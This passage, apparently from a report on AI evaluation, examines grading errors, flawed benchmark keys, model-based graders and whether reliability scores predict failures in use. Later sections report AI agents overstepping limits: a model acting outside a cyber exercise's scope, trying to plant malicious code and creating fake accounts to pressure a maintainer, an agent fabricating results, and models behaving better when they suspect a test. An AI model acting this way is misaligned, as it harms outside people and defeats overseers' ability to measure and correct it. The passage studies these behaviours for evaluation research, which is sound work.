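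The effect of grading errors on measured consistency depends on their cause. Suppose a perfect system repeats each task four times. If 3% of the tasks have a wrong answer key, the system is marked wrong on those tasks every time, and its pass^4 is 97%. If the grader instead rejects 3% of runs at random, pass^4 is 89% (0.97⁴), and the system appears inconsistent even though every run was correct.

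### Flawed questions and answer keys

When models reach 90% to 95% on a benchmark, researchers often blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked how many of these errors were the models' own mistakes. They gave several leading models 3,662 questions from 15 older benchmarks, mostly on simple mathematics, logic, reading or pictures. A person inspected each question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. The researchers corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as a problem about cows that gives the number of stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end.

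They removed 662 questions, or 18%. More than half of these came from one set of questions about pictures, and without that set the share was 10%. Both percentages are minimums, because the method misses flawed questions when every model agrees with the key.

Flaws in the benchmark accounted for most of the recorded errors in eight of the 14 benchmarks without pictures. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning. But on a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so nearly all of those errors were the models' own. OpenAI's o1, at high reasoning effort, made no errors on ten of the cleaned sets and a total of 23 on the other five.

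With the false failures gone, Vendrow and colleagues could see patterns in the real ones. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up quotients that were already whole numbers. It correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then added one because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time.

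These results cover models available in January 2025. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on mathematical and rule-following families, where a family counted as correct only if all 16 runs succeeded. The two sets of results come from different questions, so comparing them doesn't directly measure progress, but they suggest that the best models now make very few mistakes on simple written problems.

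On harder benchmarks, faulty questions and grading can still account for most apparent failures. GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong on every attempt at 152 questions from three physics benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine these questions and found that the model was at fault on only four. The other failures came from faulty questions, wrong answer keys, or graders that did not recognise a correct answer.

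Such errors can also distort comparisons between models. On PHYBench, the original grader gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After the corrections, they scored 89.9% and 90.2%. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and dropped the faulty ones, which favours that model. The effect is limited, since GPT-5.6-Sol would still have scored about 78% if it had failed all 13 dropped questions.

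GPT-5.6-Sol's score on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in theoretical physics, rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after Ansari and colleagues repaired 29 questions. This comparison is cleaner because they used the same grader throughout and dropped only one other question. A repair could make a question easier by supplying a missing assumption, although the researchers say they did not simplify the physics.

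Software can help find wrong answer keys. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks benchmarks in which a model translates questions into database queries. The agent flagged 274 of 498 examples in one benchmark, and people confirmed errors in 228 of them, or 46% of the whole set. It also found 138 of the 161 errors that a separate team of experts had reported.

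### The τ-bench airline tasks

τ-bench accepts only one outcome for each customer-service task, so a mistake in the answer key turns correct service into a failure. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked its tasks by hand. In one airline task, the company's policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted neither, but the answer key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate. In a retail task, the key exchanged an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. An agent that followed the written policy would fail both tasks.

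Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of this check. They list other errors in those tasks, including wrong passenger details, ambiguous requests and flights on dates that had already passed. Cuadron and colleagues released a repaired version of the benchmark.

Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on the remaining 26 tasks. All the agents were more accurate on the smaller set, and almost all were more predictable, with the largest improvement in calibration. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on each of 50 tasks and completes 45 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If errors in the answer keys turn ten of those successes into failures, its recorded success rate is 70%, and it appears overconfident by 20 percentage points.

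Outcome consistency did not reliably improve, which is what one would expect if the keys were wrong. An agent that gives the same correct service five times has an outcome consistency of 1 whether the key is right or wrong, but a wrong key lowers its pass^5 on that task from 100% to 0%.

A model can do part of this checking. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual checks of the airline tasks with checks by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received the record of a failed run, the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the key contradicted the policy or the information the tools had returned. Because they saw only failed runs, they could not find a wrong key when the agent had made the same mistake and passed.

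### Model-based graders

Fixed rules cannot grade every kind of answer, so testers often use a language model as the grader. A model can recognise that two differently worded answers agree, but it also accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. In the block-stacking study that Samani and Atkeson describe, GPT-4 accepted most of the invalid plans, so it recorded only eight failures in 100 plans when there were 45. The correction formula would recover the true figure, but it divides by only 0.14 here, so a chance change of one percentage point in the recorded rate would move the corrected estimate by about seven points.

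Zhao warns of three biases in such graders. A grader that compares two answers may prefer one because of its position, which testers can detect by swapping the order. It may prefer longer answers, which they can detect by padding an answer without adding content. It may also favour its own output, so a grader from another company is a useful check.

A grading bias that differs between systems can make equally reliable systems look unequal. Suppose two bots, one terse and one wordy, each fail 1% of the time, and the grader misses 10% of each bot's failures. If the grader rejects 3% of the terse bot's correct answers but only 1% of the wordy bot's, it records failure rates of 3.9% and 1.9%. The tester would need a separate correction for each bot.

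To measure a grader's errors, people have to grade some of the same runs, preferably without seeing the grader's verdict. Suppose the 1% system from the earlier example completes 10,000 runs. The grader flags 387, of which 90 are real failures, and passes the other 9,613, of which ten are failures. Experts could check all 387 flagged runs and remove every false rejection. The missed failures are much harder to find, because a random sample of 200 passed runs has an 81% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample contained no failures, the upper limit on missed failures would be about 140 at 95% confidence.

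Kelly and colleagues audited only the answers to *Humanity's First Exam* that the grader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had marked wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed one such answer for each of the 1,492 combinations of model and question that had any, and the researchers assumed that the model's other wrong answers to that question had failed for the same reason. About 3% of the 5,552 answers marked wrong were possibly correct or defensible, which is about 0.3% of all 58,752 runs.

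Random false rejections at that rate would make an otherwise perfect model fail nearly 5% of its families, because each family requires 16 successes. If the false rejections always fell on the same few questions, the model would fail closer to 1%. In either case, grading errors of this kind cannot explain most of the shortfall in the exam's results.

The audit does not estimate how many failed runs the grader passed. The grader passed about 53,000 runs. If one in 200 of those passes was wrong, it missed about 265 failures, more than the roughly 170 doubtful rejections. The researchers checked some of the auditor's labels themselves but did not validate them with human annotators. A second model assigned the same cause of failure as the auditor in 84% of cases. Zhao points out that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, so his proposal relies on cases audited by experts.

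Experts make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their labels with those of an earlier expert review and found one disagreement, in which the earlier reviewer had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Zhao says that a grader's error rates may differ between languages and between groups of users.

### When the verdict is unclear

**Partly correct work.** In 40% of the failed combinations in *Humanity's First Exam*, the auditor judged that the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. The second model's figure was 32%. In 42 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. A person reading the working might notice the slip, but a program that reads only the last line would use the wrong answer.

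Partial credit suits work that someone will finish or correct, such as a draft report. In other work, it can hide total failures. A payment form with one wrong digit in the account number is almost entirely correct but still sends the money to the wrong place. Testers can show this difference, which an average mark hides, by reporting how many results were fully correct, how many were usable after correction and how many were unusable.

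**Correct results obtained by forbidden means.** *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent using DeepSeek-V3 was given the task of reproducing published research by running its code, but ran into errors and typed invented values into a file instead. A grader that checked only the number would pass the run if an invented value matched the published one. Similarly, τ-bench would not detect that an agent had read another customer's record before making the right booking, because the final database would still be correct.

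Requiring one approved route would be too strict, because there are often several legitimate ways to complete a task. Ansari and colleagues, for instance, accepted any derivation that reached the right answer. Without prescribing a route, a grader can check the record of the run against a written list of forbidden actions and fail any run that includes one, even if the result is right. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model for this kind of check and acknowledge that its judgements may be unreliable.

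Users with different requirements can grade the same results differently. Suppose a support bot hands 20% of conversations to a person and gives a wrong answer in another 2%. A company with staff on call may count a handover as good service and record a failure rate of 2%. A company that bought the bot to answer customers at night, when no staff are available, would record 22%. Neither company has made a grading error, so the correction formula does not apply, and the average of 12% would not describe either company's experience.

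The same problem arises when testers recruit people to judge an email's tone. Two judges may disagree because one has misread the email, or because they prefer different kinds of email. More training or a second reading can resolve the first kind of disagreement. For the second, Zhao would have the assessor specify whose requirements count and who is judging, because the people who grade a service may differ from those who use it.

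## Whether the measures predict failures in use

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts what happens in use. An airline that picks the more consistent of two agents assumes that this agent will fail fewer customers. That assumption needs separate evidence, because a repeatable score may be only weakly related to failures in use. Zhao likewise treats measuring benchmark performance and predicting future failures as different questions.

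Incremental validity is the improvement in a forecast that comes from adding a new score to one people already have. Developers publish accuracy anyway, so a reliability score helps with forecasting only if it predicts failures better than accuracy does alone. One way to measure the improvement is to ask how much of the difference between systems' success rates in use the scores explain. Let $r_{UA}$ be the correlation of success in use with accuracy, $r_{UR}$ its correlation with the reliability score, and $r_{AR}$ the correlation between the two scores. Accuracy alone explains a share $r_{UA}^2$ of the variance, and the two scores together explain

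$$\frac{r_{UA}^2+r_{UR}^2-2\,r_{UA}\,r_{UR}\,r_{AR}}{1-r_{AR}^2}$$

A weak predictor of success in use can add more to accuracy than a strong predictor that is closely correlated with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues did not measure success in use, so the correlations with it in this example are invented. Suppose accuracy and overall reliability each had a correlation of 0.8 with success in use. Accuracy alone would explain 64% of the variance. Adding overall reliability would raise the share only to 67%, because the two scores have a correlation of 0.92 in Princeton's combined table. Robustness has a correlation of only 0.31 with accuracy in the same table, so adding it instead would raise the share to 71%, even if its correlation with success in use were only 0.5.

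### What a proper test requires

Researchers have to choose their measures and record the scores before release, because once failures are known, they can pick whichever measure happens to fit. A score may also become less useful once developers try to improve it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

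The test requires many systems. With 15 independent systems, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.93. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant improvement from 64% to 67%, a study would need about 100 systems. Successive models from one company resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated systems.

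Researchers have to count both the failures and the total use of each system, under one definition of failure. The systems also have to do comparable work. A company may give its best agent the hardest cases, which would make a high score appear to cause failures. It could avoid this by assigning each incoming conversation at random to one of several versions of its bot. It could then grade a sample from each version and compare the failure rates with the scores it recorded beforehand.

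The same score can also correspond to very different failure rates in use, depending on whether a person checks the agent's work. If an agent fails in 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those failures, 1% of tasks reach the customer with a failure, compared with 10% without a reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between use with and without review, and argue that an agent working without review needs to be much more reliable.

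The last requirement is to compare how well the reliability score and accuracy predict the same failures in the same systems. Without this comparison, researchers could credit the reliability score for a forecast they could have made just as well from accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum consistency and safety scores before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. To set a sensible minimum, the organisation would need to know what failure rate each score corresponds to, which their study does not provide. Zhao's proposed procedure for assessing reliability also needs validation as a whole.

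### Incidents matched to measures afterwards

The evidence that Rabanser and colleagues offer for the practical value of their measures is a set of well-known failures:

- **Replit.** The company's coding assistant deleted a production database, the live data behind a working product, despite instructions forbidding it.
- **Operator.** OpenAI's agent for using websites made a purchase without the user's confirmation.
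- **New York City.** The city government's chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law.
- **Air Canada.** The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused the refund because its policy did not allow one after travel. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay damages.

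Rabanser and colleagues then name the measures that, in their view, could have given early warning.

| Incident | Matched measures | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Harm severity, prompt robustness | Irreversible actions; a ban that fails when reworded |
| Operator | Compliance, consistency of actions | Purchases without confirmation; unusual sequences of actions |
| New York City | Calibration, outcome consistency | Confident wrong answers; different answers to the same question |
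| Air Canada | Calibration, risk–coverage analysis | Confident wrong answers; failure to refer the customer elsewhere |

The paper concludes that systematic testing could have identified the weaknesses behind the first three incidents before release. Its matching of incidents to measures is plausible but gives little evidence that the measures predict failures. The paper made the matches after the failures were public, and its twelve measures cover most of the ways an agent can go wrong, so almost any incident would fit one of them. It also did not test the products involved, so nobody knows how they would have scored.

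The comparison also leaves out systems that had no incident. If 90% of systems with a serious incident score badly on prompt robustness, but so do 90% of systems without one, the score does not help predict incidents.

Some of the matched measures could have missed the failure even if someone had run them. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter to a US government standards body from most of the same researchers, says that the New York chatbot gave "different (and incorrect) answers to ten journalists asking the same question". Outcome consistency measures only whether repeated attempts agree in succeeding or failing, so if all ten answers were wrong, the chatbot would score a perfect 1 on that question.

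Similarly, if Operator skipped the confirmation step every time, its sequence of actions would be highly consistent. A compliance test could catch this failure if it included purchases and a rule requiring confirmation.

One confident wrong answer is also weak evidence about calibration, because a perfectly calibrated chatbot is wrong on one in 20 of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. A tester would need many of the Air Canada chatbot's answers, with a confidence figure for each, to know whether it was overconfident.

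The Replit failure may have been too rare for a small test to catch. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each. If an agent destroyed data in one run out of 10,000, 130 runs would have about a 1.3% chance of including such a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues also discuss Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose behaviour changed over long conversations in early 2023. In one conversation, it tried to persuade a user to leave his spouse, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Rabanser and colleagues say consistency measures would capture this change in behaviour. But the measures they define compare separate runs of the same task, so a chatbot that deteriorated in the same way every time could still score well. Detecting the deterioration requires testing long conversations.

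These cases show that the failures the measures describe occur in real products and can be costly. They may also help a developer decide what to test. It is still unknown whether a product with better scores would have had fewer incidents.

### Why incident reports give no failure rate

The Princeton letter recommends a system for reporting AI agent failures, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with each incident labelled by reliability dimension. Such a database could reveal failures that no tester had thought of. Calculating a failure rate from it would also require knowing the total amount of use and the share of failures that people report.

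Suppose a database lists 40 incidents for Bot X, which handled 20 million conversations, and 10 for Bot Y, which handled one million. The reported rates are 2 and 10 per million conversations. But if customers report 5% of Bot X's failures and 50% of Bot Y's, the true rates are 40 and 20 per million, so Bot X fails more often despite its lower reported rate. News reports are an even less reliable guide to frequency, because journalists choose failures that are unusual or alarming.

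Even a company with complete records has to decide which runs to count when it calculates a failure rate. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found the first three incidents, six runs in all, by searching about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which it thought the model might have reached the internet. That is a rate of about one run in 23,500. In August, it found the fourth incident, a single run, in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents but no others as severe. The rate across this larger set was seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million.

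The two figures differ by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because the larger search included many runs in which such an incident could hardly happen. A first scan found signs of internet access in about 2% of the transcripts (9.2 million of 481 million). Neither figure measures how likely a model is to attack an outside system when it has the opportunity.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measured how well models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, in runs with internet access deliberately switched on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs are independent).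 Across all the models involved, the count was 10 of 122 runs, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). These rates come from difficult hacking exercises with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so they cannot be applied to ordinary requests.

### Forecasts from replayed traffic

OpenAI has come closer to a proper test by forecasting how often a new model will show unwanted behaviours and checking the forecast after release. Its method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, starts with recent conversations between users and an older model. Software removes the older model's reply and has the new model write another. The researchers use the rate of unwanted behaviours in the new replies as their forecast, then measure the rate in real traffic after release.

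This approach largely avoids having to construct an operational profile, because the conversations already contain requests in users' own words and in the usual proportions. It still assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before they saw any data from real use, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit it.

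The researchers also made forecasts from a set of deliberately challenging prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a forum post about the study, compares these with the forecasts from replayed traffic, for the types of behaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts from replayed traffic got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, and those from the challenging prompts 54% of the time.

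The 54% is little better than chance. Challenging prompts are useful for finding faults, but here they barely helped predict whether a given fault would become more or less common in use. Many of the best-known benchmarks also consist of difficult cases, so this result is a reason to doubt that changes in their scores predict changes in everyday failures. The evidence is indirect, because the study looked at unwanted behaviour rather than wrong answers.

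A forecast can get the direction of a change right and still be far off on the rate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies from the old model. If the forecast for the new model is 12 and the real figure is 30, the forecast counts as correct on direction, although it is too low by a factor of 2.5. Restricting the comparison to large changes also leaves out the cases that are hardest to predict, and nobody knows which cases those are until after release. The restriction applies equally to both methods, so it does not explain the gap between them.

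The forecast and the later check use the same measurement, which makes them easy to compare but can hide a shared mistake. If the grader misses half the cases of some behaviour in both sets of conversations, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates are both half the true figure.

**Rare failures.** The method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 independent messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A service that handles a billion messages would produce about 5,000 cases.

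**Agents.** According to the forum post, agents that use tools are the hardest case because their behaviour depends on things outside the conversation, such as the files on a computer. A replay has to recreate those files as they were. If the new model takes a different action from the old one, the recorded results no longer apply and new ones have to be simulated.

Outside researchers cannot easily repeat the study because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to users' private conversations. OpenAI has examined whether they could instead make forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but the people who contribute to it may not use a model the way other customers do.

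The GPT-5.4 study meets several requirements for a proper test, including fixed forecasts and a measured rate in real use. But only one of the four models had forecasts fixed this strictly, and the baseline was challenging prompts, not accuracy. The study also forecast particular unwanted behaviours directly. It therefore supports testing on realistic traffic but doesn't show whether scores for consistency, robustness or predictability forecast anything.

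### Replaying a known failure

A real incident shows what a model did once, but the same model might have acted differently on another run. In one of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. The model continued the attack in most of the new runs that Anthropic started from points in the same transcript, so the original outcome was partly luck.

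AISI used a similar method to investigate the most serious Mythos 5 run from its July 2026 test. In that run, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model at the point just before it acted, using a summary of its earlier work. A simulator supplied the results of every action, so nothing reached the internet.

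The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

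The model's answers to direct questions predicted its actions poorly. Once the summary contained about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five of the other models also frequently attacked in situations where they gave this answer. A developer who only asked the models whether the attack was acceptable would have badly underestimated how often they would carry it out.

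To see whether the behavior was limited to one scenario, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and tested eight models. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Anthropic built its own simulations after the separate incidents at the company. In one simulation, the exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Three models were included in both organisations' tests.

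| Model | Attempted delivery in AISI's exercises | Harmful conduct in Anthropic's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

Mythos 5 did worst of the three by a wide margin in both tests, but the two tests' rates for the other models differ by a factor of 30 to 100. The organisations did not count exactly the same actions, and a task with no legitimate solution probably makes a model more likely to break the rules. A rate from such a simulation is therefore not a forecast for other kinds of work.

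Replaying an incident can estimate how often the model misbehaves in that situation, but only records of real use can show how often the situation arises. AISI's exercises began with a message describing earlier failed attempts at the task. If one job in 10,000 reached such a point, and the model then misbehaved 60% of the time, the overall rate would be 6 in 100,000 jobs.

A measured rate of zero may not hold under other conditions either. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's was mostly about the attack being harmful or out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models that reason as GPT-5.5 did could misbehave more often where an attack is easier.

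### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects that it is being tested than when it believes the situation is real. If it thinks that the people and systems around it are simulated, it may take harmful actions that it would avoid in a real situation, and the test will overestimate the risk. If it thinks that someone is testing whether it follows the rules, it may behave better than usual, and the test will underestimate the risk.

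GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its rate with real internet access may therefore differ from 32%, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their replay of the original incident.

The newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but their reasoning mentioned far more often that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain in real use.

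A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could misbehave much more often in real use than in testing. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of simulated runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehavior would be 1%, but the rate in real use could be 10% if the model never suspected a test there.

Newer models show more of this awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's audits, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. Recognising a test appeared to affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information,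 nobody can correct the audit results for this effect.

Replayed conversations reduce the problem because they look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in replayed traffic as in real traffic, unlike in traditional tests. But the AISI incident arose from long tasks with tools, which are the hardest to replay.

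Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict the incidents it assessed in September. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added such tests, and says that designing tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use is an open research problem.

### Records of completed work

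Companies can also look at what happens to the work after people accept it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with the help of AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

This evidence comes from real work and includes counts of both changes and reversals. It suggests that the extra changes were no more likely than earlier ones to contain the kind of mistake that makes a team undo a change. The number of reversals can grow even if the rate stays the same. If a firm reverts 2% of changes, going from 10,000 to 20,000 changes raises reversals from 200 to 400.

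Many failures also never lead to a reversal. A developer who finds a mistake often repairs it with another change and leaves the first in place. A security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and a team may keep poor code because later work depends on it. The reversal rate also counts a change that misplaces a button the same as one that stops customers from paying. If reviewers have twice as many changes to read, they may have less time to notice problems, which could keep the rate low even if quality has fallen.

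A firm could measure failures more completely by recording later repairs, security problems and service failures for each change, and by having experts inspect a random sample of changes that nobody reverted. To learn whether a reliability score is useful, it would also need to record, before the work began, the scores of the models its developers would use. The reversal rate measures the combined work of developers, AI tools and reviewers, so by itself it cannot show whether a model with a better score would have caused fewer failures.
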